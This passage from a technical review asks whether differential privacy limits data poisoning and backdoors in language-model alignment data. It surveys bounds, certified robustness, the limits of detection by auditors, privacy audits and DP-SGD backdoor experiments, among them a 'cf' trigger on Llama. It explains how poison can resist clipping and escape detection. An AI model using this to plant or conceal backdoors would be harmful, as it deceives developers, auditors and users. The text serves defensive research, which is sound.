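The tighter calculation still does not make the record-level guarantee strong enough. To keep the bound for 250 changes below 0.5, μ must be below 0.0124. For a single release with Gaussian noise, this requires about 22 times as much noise as in the table. The corresponding ε is about 0.034, compared with 0.023 from the cruder calculation.

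DP-SGD is also more complicated than a single release because it draws random batches of data and adds noise at every step. Its profile is therefore only approximately Gaussian and has to be computed numerically. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* computes it for small image classifiers. It also adds noise to the test images, so that its guarantee covers a small visible trigger as well as the poisoned training data. There is no obvious equivalent for a trigger that is a phrase or a topic.

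### Certified robustness in federated learning

A bound on the chance of a backdoor depends on p₀, which a developer can rarely know because the contributions may already contain poison. *Certified robustness* aims to guarantee that a particular prediction would stay the same whatever k attackers did. Such a guarantee is easier to use.

Xie and colleagues derive such guarantees for classifiers from DP. They average the model's confidence in each class over the randomness of training. Let F_A be the average confidence in the most likely class and F_B the average for the runner-up. By group privacy, k attackers can at worst divide F_A by e^(kε) and multiply F_B by the same factor, leaving δ aside. The prediction survives if F_A is still larger, which holds whenever k is less than

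$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

More privacy increases the number of attackers the guarantee covers up to a point, then reduces it. With δ = 0, ε = 0.5 and confidences of 0.95 and 0.05, K is 2.9, so the guarantee covers two attackers. Halving ε would extend it to five if the confidences stayed the same. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which brings the confidences closer together. If they became 0.7 and 0.3, K would drop to 1.7 and the guarantee would cover only one attacker.

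The experiments showed the same pattern. On images of handwritten 0s and 1s, divided among 200 users, the guarantee covered the most attackers at an ε of about 0.63, where the model was still 97% accurate on clean data. Xie and colleagues give that maximum as about four attackers in one part of the paper and about five in another, which is at most about 2.5% of the users, on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for judging whether tweets were positive or negative. The number of attackers covered fell when users' data differed more from one another, as real users' data would.

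They also compared the two privacy units at an ε of about 0.4. The user-level guarantee covered about five attackers, who together could hold about 1,250 poisoned images, while the image-level guarantee covered about 12 poisoned images. The comparison is rough because the image-level experiment had only 10 users, but the difference is in the direction the calculation for 250 records would suggest.

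These certificates require training many models, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Nobody can calculate the average confidence of a neural network exactly, so Xie and colleagues estimated it by training 1,000 models. Each model uses the private data again, so under simple accounting the total ε for 1,000 models is 1,000 times the ε for one. In a less demanding version for the aeroplane and bird images, they could certify up to four attackers at a total ε of 10.15, but with only 80% statistical confidence. The result also describes an average over many models, whereas a developer of an assistant would normally train and release one.

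Text generation is also harder to certify than classification. A classifier has a top class and a runner-up, but a language model chooses one token after another, and changing an early token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) still obtain certificates for preference-trained language models, using a different technique. They divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every token, so one poisoned record can corrupt at most one model. If the winning token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, k poisoned records cannot change it.

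With preference data, voting could guarantee that sequences of eight tokens, shorter than most sentences, would stay the same. It could also guarantee a weaker property, that an attacker cannot produce a specific harmful output. In practical backdoor tests, voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every answer requires running many models.

The choice of unit also matters here. If the developer in the running example divided the records at random, the attackers could reach up to 250 models, and a certificate would require a lead of 501 votes. If all of a contributor's records went to the same model, the attackers could corrupt at most five models, and a lead of 11 votes would be enough. This method adds no noise and gives no differential privacy by itself, so much of the protection that a contributor-level guarantee offers against poisoning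 may be available without differential privacy.

### Theorems linking private and robust estimation

Statisticians call an estimator robust if it stays accurate when somebody corrupts part of the data. The median income of a town is robust. One false entry of a billion dollars in a list of 1,000 people moves the average by a million dollars, but the median only to a neighbouring value. The median is also easier to make private, because hiding one person's effect on it usually takes little noise. Dwork and Lei wrote in 2009 that "robust statistical estimators present an excellent starting point for differentially private estimators".

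Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, prove a result in the opposite direction. Suppose a private algorithm gives a good answer on clean data except with probability β. If an attacker then corrupts k records, the chance of a bad answer is at most

$$e^{k\varepsilon}(\beta + k\delta)$$

The group privacy argument for backdoors also applies to bad answers. If an algorithm gives a bad answer with probability β on clean data, the guarantee limits the effect of about ln(1/β)/ε corrupted records. To tolerate a fixed share of corrupted data as the dataset grows, both β and δ must shrink exponentially with the dataset's size. For 250 corrupted records at ε = 1, β would have to be about 10^(−109) to keep the chance of a bad answer below one half.

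Such numbers are plausible in statistics, where the best private methods for estimating the mean of a normal distribution provably have exponentially small failure probabilities. Nobody has a comparable proof for a neural network, and no feasible number of training runs could measure a probability that small. A developer also cannot simply repeat the training to make success more certain, as one might with other randomised algorithms, because every repetition leaks more private information.

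*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn a robust estimator into a private one. For each possible answer, the method finds the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to give roughly that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × that number). An answer that fits the data poorly needs many changes, so it is almost never picked. The method is private because changing one record alters each count by at most one. If the original estimator is robust, the method is also accurate, because all the answers with low counts lie close to the truth.

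Together the two results suggest that privacy and robustness are nearly the same property for some well-behaved problems, though Hopkins and colleagues caution that the relationship is more subtle in general. Their setting also differs greatly from alignment training, because they assume that the data come from a known family of distributions and try to find its true parameters. A language model has no true parameters in this sense, since very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Their basic method is also far too slow to run, and they find efficient versions only for special cases such as estimating the mean and covariance of normal distributions.

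The amount of data required is another problem. In their basic result, the number of records that guarantees an accurate answer grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at ε = 1 and with 0.5% of the records corrupted, that number is more than a trillion. If fine-tuning changed only 10 million parameters, it would still be about 1.4 billion, and the developer in the running example has 50,000. The theorem doesn't prove that this many records are necessary, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate answer with 50,000.

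Robustness in these theorems also means that the overall error stays small, and a backdoor barely affects overall error if almost nobody types its trigger. To rule out a backdoor, a developer would have to count every backdoored model as a bad answer, then show that private training on clean data almost never produces such a model. This is very hard to test for triggers that nobody has thought of.

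Both theorems assume a trusted party who sees all the raw data before adding noise. When contributors add the noise themselves and the server is not trusted, privacy and robustness can conflict.

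## How far the same guarantee limits detection from the trained model

Suppose an outside auditor receives a trained model and has to decide whether its alignment data contained poison. The auditor can question the model, search for triggers or examine the weights. The inequality that limits the attacker also limits the auditor, because the auditor's decision depends only on the output of training.

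### Detection as a test between two datasets

Take a clean dataset D and a poisoned version D′. The auditor's *false positive rate*, α, is the probability of an alarm when the developer trained on D. The *true positive rate* is the probability of an alarm when the developer trained on D′. In the calculations for the attacker, the set O in the definition of DP contained all the models with the backdoor. If O instead contains all the models that would make the auditor raise an alarm, the same group privacy argument gives, for k poisoned records,

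$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\alpha + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

If ε = 1, δ = 0 and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of clean models, no test can catch one poisoned record more than 2.7% of the time, or three poisoned records more than about 20% of the time. (With δ = 0.00001, the limit for three records rises by only about 0.01 percentage points.) For five records the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit on detection.

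Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove that DP is equivalent to two limits on a test's errors. The first is the inequality above with k = 1. The second matters to an auditor who worries more about missing poison than about false alarms. Under this limit, at ε = 1, the auditor would have to flag at least 97.3% of clean models to miss no more than 1% of the models trained with one poisoned record.

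Even when the alarm goes off, it is weak evidence of poisoning. With δ = 0, an alarm can multiply the odds that the data contain k poisoned records by at most e^(kε). If one dataset in 100 contained three poisoned records and the rest were clean, an alarm at ε = 1 would raise the probability of poisoning from 1% to at most 17%.

### Tighter limits for larger attacks

The formula is looser than necessary for larger attacks. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) derive the exact limit in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* by applying both inequalities at every step from the clean dataset to the poisoned one. At ε = 1, four poisoned records can raise the alarm rate from 1% to at most 54.6%, so the test misses at least 45.4% of the poisoned models. A fifth record can shrink the missed share by at most a factor of e, to 16.7%, so the true positive rate cannot exceed 83.3%. The same refinement also limits the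 attacker's success. With p₀ = 0.001, seven poisoned records can produce the backdoor at most 78% of the time, whereas the simpler formula gave no limit.

For Gaussian noise, the limit is even tighter at Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + kμ), which is the earlier expression for the attacker with α in place of p₀. The table shows the highest possible true positive rate when the auditor accepts a 1% false alarm rate.

| Units changed | Simple formula, ε = 1, δ = 0 | Exact limit, ε = 1, δ = 0 | Gaussian noise, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 |
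|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 6.4% |
| 5 | No limit | 83.3% | 16.2% |
| 7 | No limit | 97.7% | 32.6% |
| 12 | No limit | Over 99.9% | 81.3% |

Large published values of ε can also make detection look easier than it is. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) discusses an image classifier trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Judging from those two numbers alone, a test with 10% false alarms might catch a single record 99.95% of the time. A full analysis of the same training run puts the maximum at 61%. The run satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1.57, so a test with 1% false alarms can detect one poisoned record at most 22% of the time and three at most 99% of the time.

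The 2020 US Census, with its ε of 19.61, is a more extreme case. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito et al., 2026) shows that the guarantee from which the Census Bureau calculated that figure is as strict, at 1% false alarms, as pure DP with ε = 4.25. A test for one changed unit therefore has a true positive rate of at most about 70%. So a developer who reports a large ε may still have a model in which nobody can reliably find a single poisoned record.

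### When poison is both weak and invisible

In the running example, the contributor-level guarantee with Gaussian noise limits the five attackers to producing the backdoor at most 4% of the time, and an auditor with a 1% false-alarm rate to detecting the attack at most 16% of the time. The record-level guarantee does not effectively limit either rate when the attackers contribute 250 records. The backdoor may then succeed, and whether anyone can detect it depends on the attack and the test.

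Oprea and Jagielski write that if an attack is reasonably small, "differential privacy cannot reveal that the poisoning attack has occurred". However, at least one test can detect a reliable attack. Suppose poisoned data produce the backdoor in 90% of training runs and clean data produce it in 0.1%. Entering the trigger and checking the model's answer then detects poisoning with a 90% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. Differential privacy can rule out such a test only by making the attack less reliable.

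These probabilities are over many possible training runs, but a developer usually releases only one model. DP makes it rare for the backdoor to form. If it does form, it can be as strong as any other backdoor and is no harder to find because of DP, so anyone who types the trigger will see it.

An auditor who finds no sign of poisoning in a model trained with differential privacy (DP) has learned little about whether the data is poisoned. If the developer later trains another model on the same records without DP, the poison may take full effect.

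### Why a real auditor does worse

The limits above apply to the best possible test, which compares how likely training on each of the two datasets is to produce the observed model. Running that test requires knowing both datasets and those probabilities. A real auditor has only one model, with no counterpart trained on clean data to compare it with. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning doesn't avoid the limit either, because the earlier model contains no information about the alignment data.

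Detection is harder still when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. An auditor who tries 1,000 candidate phrases and wants a false alarm on no more than 1% of clean models can allow each phrase a false positive rate of only about 0.001%, if false alarms on different phrases are independent. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the test for the correct phrase would then catch three poisoned records at most 0.02% of the time, compared with at most 20% for an auditor who knew the trigger.

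These limits don't apply to a developer who can still read the raw data instead of relying on the trained model. A word screen that catches every record containing a strange phrase works equally well whether the developer later trains with ε = 0.1 or without privacy. The developer can also check how well the trained model fits each record, and private training may make this check more effective.

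### Finding records that a private model fits badly

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) proposes ranking training records by their *loss*, which is high when the model predicts a record badly. An ordinary neural network can memorise a few hundred poisoned records, so their loss ends up low, like that of clean records. A privately trained network learns mostly what many records have in common, so the poisoned records keep a high loss and move towards the top of the ranking.

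They tested this on a small image classifier and 60,000 handwritten digits. Each poisoned image had four altered pixels in one corner and a label one digit too high. They first trained the classifier normally, then with DP-SGD at several noise levels, including a version that clipped each example's gradient but added no noise. They scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. A score of 100% means every poisoned image ranks above every clean one, while a random order scores about 1% if 1% of the images are poisoned.

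| Share poisoned | Attack success, ordinary training | Detection score, ordinary training | Attack success, clipping only | Detection score, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48% | 73% | 0.2% | 91% |
| 1% | 97% | 27% | 0.4% | 92% |
| 5% | 98% | 15% | 0.3% | 95% |

With ordinary training, more poison made the attack stronger and the poisoned images harder to find, because the network had learned them. Clipping reversed both effects and lowered accuracy on clean images by only about one percentage point. So poison that leaves almost no trace in the model can be very easy to find in the data, if the data is still available.

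Very little of this improvement came from the privacy guarantee. Clipping without noise gives no finite ε, and adding noise raised the detection score by at most three points. Even the largest noise level in that comparison, a tenth of the clipping length, would give an ε far too large to be useful.

Noise mattered more in another of their experiments, where a network learned to compress and reconstruct images of digits, with letters as the outliers. When letters made up 10% of the data, the detection score was 72% with ordinary training, 78% with clipping alone and 97% with noise at ten times the clipping length. But at 50 times the clipping length, the noise kept the network from learning the digits properly, and the score for a dataset with 0.1% letters fell from almost 100% to 66%.

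Du and colleagues also prove a theorem that matches this pattern. It gives a minimum difference between the average loss on an outlier and on normal data. This minimum falls as the number of outliers grows and when ε is too large or too small. But the theorem is of little use for choosing an ε. With losses between 0 and 1, 60,000 records and 95% confidence, it guarantees a difference above zero only if ε is below about 0.0015, even for a single outlier. The experiments worked at much weaker privacy levels than the theorem covers.

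No published test seems to have applied the method to a language model's alignment data. The closest experiment in the 2019 work used a small network that predicts the next entry in a computer system's log, much as a language model predicts the next word. The best earlier version had missed 619 of 16,838 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. One version with DP missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms. However, the training data contained only normal sessions and no poison, so the experiment tested how well the network recognized new anomalies.

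The method would probably find some kinds of alignment poison and miss others. A pancake recipe given in reply to a question about Portugal should have a high loss in a model that hasn't learned the trigger. The innocent-looking answers in Phantom Transfer probably would not, because they resemble ordinary short replies. Swapped preferences, which are also hard to spot by reading, probably fall somewhere in between.

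False alarms could also affect some honest contributors more than others. Du and colleagues cite research that found private training reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups, and acknowledge that their method exploits the same effect. In alignment data, the records with the highest loss might include honest requests in rare languages, and a developer who deleted them automatically would make the model worse for people who use those languages.

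The ranking isn't private either. Du and colleagues protect the data during training but not during detection, when someone looks up individual records and their losses. That is acceptable under central DP, but the method does not work the same way if contributors keep their records or add noise before sending them.

### Using poison to audit privacy

Privacy researchers also plant poison deliberately, to measure how much a training procedure leaks. A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, and the true value may be much lower. An *audit* gives a lower limit by finding a test that works. If a test raises an alarm on a fraction p₁ of models trained with k planted records and on a fraction p₀ of models trained without them, then with δ = 0

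$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) applied this to DP-SGD on small classifiers. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data to choose the best threshold for an alarm, then trained another 500 of each to measure the two rates. They reported lower bounds on ε that hold with 99% confidence. With 500 models of each kind, even a perfect test for one record can establish only that ε is at least 4.54.

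A standard backdoor made a poor probe. On images of clothing, it never gave an audited ε above 0.11, even with clipping and no noise. The researchers then designed poison to withstand clipping. They chose an input that points in the direction in which the real data vary least, so that even a small push from the poison stands out. On a small network that told T-shirts from trousers, this gave the following results, taking the best over 1, 2, 4 and 8 planted records and several training settings:

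| ε from the proof | Highest audited ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 2.43 |

An audited ε of 0.89 corresponds to multiplying the alarm rate by about 2.4 for each planted record, whereas the proof at ε = 4 allows a factor of 55. The audited value also depended on details that the proof ignores, such as how random the starting weights were. With the most random starting weights tested, it was at most 0.18 at ε = 4.

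The attack moved the model much less than the guarantee permits, which is good news for a developer worried about poison. The test was also much weaker than the guarantee permits, even though the testers had designed the poison and had 1,000 models to calibrate the test on. An auditor looking for someone else's poison would probably do worse.

A high audited ε proves that a few records can noticeably change the model and that at least one test can detect the change. A low audited ε may only mean that the auditor chose weak poison or a bad test. Putting an audited ε of 0.17 into the group privacy formula therefore does not show that the model can tolerate six times as many poisoned records as the proof allows.

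Later audits have shown that much of the gap comes from realistic data, not loose mathematics. According to Gomez and colleagues, when auditors may choose the entire training set, however unnatural, their results nearly match the calculated limits. An attacker who contributes a few records to a large alignment dataset doesn't have that freedom, but a vendor who supplies most of the data comes closer to it.

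Audits of language models use planted records called *canaries*. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports audits of a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails with ε set to 4 and 8. The audits mostly gave values above 1 when fine-tuning changed all the weights, but not always when it trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes inserting several copies of each canary into the fine-tuning data, as a poisoner might. These tests use email text, and their canaries are meant to leave a detectable trace, whereas a poisoner wants to change the model's behaviour without leaving one.

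Strong privacy makes even optimised canaries hard to detect. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that optimised canary images gave higher audited values than random or mislabelled ones at weaker privacy levels, but not consistently at ε = 1. The paper's main explanation is that the noise hides what the model has memorised.

Such audits measure only what a model reveals about the planted records. *Truth Serum* (2022) points out that an attacker can also use poisoned data to make a model leak other people's data. DP still protects those people, because the guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one.

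## Clipping and noise in private training: what the experiments show

DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network privately, can suppress a backdoor made from many more poisoned records than its guarantee covers, but the suppression disappears if the attacker adds enough records. An experiment on a language model that classifies film reviews shows both outcomes. Earlier experiments on smaller models seemed to contradict each other, partly because most tested only a small part of this range of poisoned-record counts.

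### One step of DP-SGD

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the developer draws a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient has one number per weight, and moving the weights in the opposite direction makes the model fit that record better. Ordinary training averages the gradients and moves the weights opposite to the average, so a record with a longer gradient has more influence on the step.

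DP-SGD first shortens every gradient longer than a limit C to length C, without changing its direction. It then adds the gradients together, adds random noise to the sum, and divides by the batch size B:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The noise multiplier σ sets the amount of noise relative to C. Clipping has to come first. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) notes that without it, one example could have an unlimited effect on the sum, so no fixed amount of noise could hide it. A larger σ lowers ε, while more training steps or larger batches raise it.

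The developer in the running example has 50,000 records. Suppose each batch contains 500 of them, with C = 1 and σ = 1. One poisoned record has a gradient of length 40, and the clean records' gradients are all shorter than 1. In ordinary training, the poisoned record moves the average by 40/500, or 0.08. DP-SGD cuts its gradient to length 1, so it moves the average by 1/500, or 0.002.

Suppose the batch instead contains 40 poisoned records, each with a gradient of length 1 pointing in the same direction. Together they also move the average by 0.08. Clipping doesn't change these gradients because none exceeds the limit.

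In any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 before averaging and 0.002 afterwards. The single clipped record shifts the average by the same 0.002, so the noise hides it well. Together, the 40 quiet records shift the average by 40 times the noise's standard deviation.

The difference between few and many records persists over a whole training run. If the developer goes through the data three times, in 300 steps, each record appears in about three batches and contributes a total push of at most 3 before averaging. The noise points in a new random direction at every step, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 17. Ten poisoned records that always push the same way reach 30, less than twice the noise, while the attackers' 250 records reach 750, or 43 times the noise. Real poison would have a smaller total push, because its gradients rarely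 keep their full length and direction throughout training.

Noise also damages the rest of the model. If fine-tuning changes 10 million weights, the noise added at each step has a length of about 3,160, while the sum of the 500 clipped gradients has a length of at most 500. The model can still learn because the gradients from many honest records point in similar directions over many steps. A lesson found in only a few records is much more likely to be lost in the noise, whether an attacker or the developer put it there.

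### One poisoned record or many

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) tests DP-SGD as a defence because poisoned examples tended to have larger gradients than clean ones, often pointing in different directions. In one test, the researchers added a white square to 1% of a set of clothing images and labelled those images as coats. The poisoned images had much larger gradients early in training, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the end, once the model had learned to associate the square with coats. Clipping therefore has to limit the influence of poisoned examples before the model learns the backdoor.

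Their main tests used an attack without a trigger, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen record. The model was a simple classifier of customers' purchases. With ordinary training, a single poisoned record succeeded in 47% of attempts. Clipping to a length of 0.1 reduced this to 9%.

Clipping protected much less against the attack when the attacker could add several records. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping length, although the attacker needed an average of 5.4 records at the tightest setting, compared with 1.1 at the loosest. Adding noise with σ = 0.4 reduced the attack's success rate to 7%, but the classifier lost about three-quarters of its accuracy.

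Hong and colleagues also tested an attack that used thousands of identical images to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy. With poison equal to 40% of the clean data, accuracy fell by 18% under ordinary training and by 22% with clipping at a length of 2. Clipping limits each record's influence separately, so it can fail to help when so many records push the model in the same direction.

Attackers can also design poison with clipping in mind, as Jagielski and colleagues did for their audits. Standard poison is designed to produce large gradients, because doubling a gradient's size halves the number of records required. Clipping removes that advantage, so a test that uses only standard poison can make DP-SGD look safer than it is.

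### When private training made things worse

Oprea and Jagielski argue that the privacy guarantee itself does not protect against poisoning. Their experiments on handwritten 3s and 5s, described earlier, used objective perturbation, a private method that adds noise to the function that training minimises instead of clipping gradients and adding noise to them at every step. On their scale, 0 means the defence completely removes the effect of the poison, and 1 means it is no better than ordinary training. The stricter guarantee did worse, with a median score of 27.28 at ε = 0.5 compared with 9.23 at ε = 2.

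They then tried clipping without noise, which gives no privacy guarantee:

| Clipping length | Accuracy on clean data | Median score | Cases in which clipping beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 95.7% | 1 | – |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | Under 25% |

Clipping gradients to a moderate length helped about half the time, but clipping them too tightly did harm. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that Hong and colleagues' success with DP-SGD may have come from clipping rather than from privacy.

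The scores for objective perturbation include the damage done by the privacy noise. The digits most affected by poison were also the ones the private classifier most often got wrong without it (a correlation of −0.83 between the effect of the poison and private accuracy). Counting both kinds of damage is a fair way to judge whether a developer should switch to private training for security, but it does not show that the attacker had 27 times as much influence over the private model.

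### PATE, label noise and the choice of optimizer

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) compared several private methods on small images, with a patch in one corner as the trigger. One of the methods, PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), divides the private data among many teacher models, 200 in most of the tests. The teachers vote on labels for a separate set of public images, and PATE adds noise to the vote counts. A student model then learns from the public images and the winning labels.

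PATE gave the best results without noise, and therefore without differential privacy. Its results depended most on a threshold that discarded images on which too few teachers agreed. As in the voting method of Ghitu and Wicker, each poisoned record reaches only one of the voting models, so a few records cannot change many votes. PATE's success against backdoors is therefore weak evidence that privacy noise helps.

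At ε = 1, DP-SGD and two label DP methods stopped practically all attacks when the attacker poisoned up to 10% of one class. On CIFAR-10, 10% of a class is 500 images, or 1% of the training data. The defence lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. A looser guarantee was often enough. At ε = 2, DP-SGD kept the attack success rate at or below 1% with 88.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. One of the label DP methods reached 89.5% accuracy at the same ε. These backdoors depend on wrong labels, which may explain why adding noise to the labels alone worked so well.

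Stronger attacks were more successful, and the training settings also mattered. When Razmi and colleagues varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, the same increase in noise reduced accuracy and attack success by different amounts. The backdoor was less successful with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, but accuracy also fell slightly more. The attack behaved differently with a low learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping. They speculate that the classifier could hardly learn the normal images under these settings but still retained the trigger because it was more repetitive and striking.

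### A backdoor in a language model

The most relevant evidence comes from Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. They trained a small set of added weights and a final layer on Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The training set, SST-2, contains 67,349 sentences. To poison a sentence, they inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position and changed the label to the one the attacker wanted. The training data is not alignment data, and the model chooses between two labels instead of writing text.

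They repeated each test five times. The average attack success rates were:

| Poisoned records | Share of the data | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 1% | Almost 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training made an attack with 67 poisoned records almost certain to fail, when it would otherwise have been almost certain to succeed, but it made practically no difference with 3,367. The running example's 250 records fall between the table's second and third rows, where the success rate rises from under 4% to about 50%, so the table gives only a rough idea of how such an attack would do.

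The protection lowered accuracy by up to 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. For 67 poisoned records, the looser guarantee (ε = 8) looks like the better choice, because it suppresses the backdoor almost as well as ε = 1 and loses much less accuracy.

Waheed and colleagues connect the pattern to group privacy, which also gives less protection as the number of poisoned records grows. The theory matches this general trend but cannot explain the measured success rates. Even the tighter Gaussian calculation for ε = 1 allows a success rate above 50% with 12 records, and at ε = 8 the theory gives almost no useful limit. It therefore does not guarantee the suppression of 67 records seen with this attack and training run, and a cleverer attacker might overcome it.

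The value of ε also made little difference. At 673 records, the results under the two guarantees differed by less than the uncertainty from having only five runs. At 3,367 records, training with the stricter guarantee did slightly worse. Clipping, which both versions use, may account for much of the effect of private training, but the published comparison has no run with clipping alone.

An experiment on memorisation separates the effects of clipping and noise. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They then gave four small language models the text that preceded each planted value and checked whether the models completed it with that value. The next table gives the fewest repetitions at which a model reproduced at least half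 of the values.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

With DP-SGD, none of the models reproduced any planted value, even after 50 repetitions. Clipping delayed memorisation in two models, but the noise was needed to prevent it. This matches the calculation for one training step, in which clipping does little against many records that push in the same direction. The comparison with backdoors is imperfect, because a model has to learn much more to reproduce a phone number than to associate one strange word with a positive review.

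VaultGemma resisted poisoning even when the fine-tuning was not private. Its developers had used differential privacy during pretraining, so the protection may carry over to later stages. Hong and colleagues saw a similar effect in their purchase classifier. When the classifier had first been trained privately on clean data, a single poisoned record added during ordinary retraining succeeded in 17% of attempts, compared with 47% without the earlier private training. An attacker who could add several records still succeeded every time.

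Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove out-of-place words from both the training data and the test inputs. It kept the attack success rate at about 7–8% however many records they poisoned, and lowered accuracy by about two points. With 3,367 poisoned records, ONION was far more effective than private training.

ONION can easily remove a trigger like "cf", but a topic or an ordinary phrase would be much harder to remove. Still, a developer who holds the raw data can use both defences, but one who cannot read the text loses ONION, the defence that worked against the largest attack.

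### Why the results disagree

The number of poisoned records explains much of the disagreement. Clipping looked effective when Hong and colleagues allowed the attacker one record and ineffective when they allowed several. DP-SGD would have looked excellent as a defence if Waheed and colleagues had tested only 67 poisoned records, and worthless if they had tested only 3,367.

But the number of records does not fully explain the results. At ε = 1, with about 1% of the data poisoned and a similar number of records, the attack by Razmi and colleagues failed, while the attack on Llama succeeded half the time. The two experiments used different models, triggers and training settings. On CIFAR-10, training also changed only the last layers of the image classifier, so the poison could affect less of the model.

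It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned records or their share matters more under private training. Waheed and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so both rose together. In the calculation for one training run, a given level of privacy sets the maximum influence of each record relative to the noise. This suggests that the number matters more, as Souly and colleagues found for ordinary training. If so, adding a million clean records could not make 3,367 poisoned ones harmless. Testing this would require changing the amount of clean data while keeping ε and the number of poisoned records the same.

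Waheed and colleagues report attack success and lost accuracy separately, whereas Oprea and Jagielski combine them in one score. Private training can therefore look good in the first kind of test and bad in the second, even when it affects the model in the same way. Separate measures are more useful for alignment, because a model that complies with a dangerous request after a trigger needs a different remedy from one that has become less helpful in general.

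In these experiments, "differential privacy" refers to several different algorithms. Objective perturbation, DP-SGD and PATE can all offer a guarantee with the same ε, but objective perturbation does not clip gradients during training, and PATE relies on voting. A developer who wants to resist poisoning should test the particular algorithm and settings, because ε alone is a poor guide to how many poisoned records the model will tolerate in practice.

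### How much accuracy the protection costs

Defences without a privacy guarantee can involve the same trade-off between accuracy and protection. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies image classifiers trained with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. The penalty limits the effect of a small trigger but also makes legitimate details harder to fit.

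In the main test of longer training, the attacker poisoned 2% of the images. With the strongest penalty, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time after 90 passes through the data, and accuracy was 75.2%. After 450 passes, accuracy had risen to 79.1% and attack success to 70.7%. A weaker penalty gave nearly the same results after 90 passes, with 79.2% accuracy and 72.0% attack success.

So a defence may look strong only because training stopped early. A developer using DP-SGD may want to train longer to recover lost accuracy. That would give the poison more chances to take effect, and it would weaken the privacy guarantee unless the developer added more noise. Granziol's results are a reason to test for the backdoor again after any such change, although they do not show that DP-SGD would behave the same way.

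Granziol also shows mathematically how poison can be effective and hard to detect at the same time. The proof uses kernel regression, a simpler method that can stand in for a very wide neural network. Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned records, at a distance r from an input that contains the trigger. Up to a constant, their effect on the prediction and the warning sign they leave are

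$$\text{effect} = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\,\frac{m}{c+m}, \qquad \text{warning sign} = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\text{effect})^2$$

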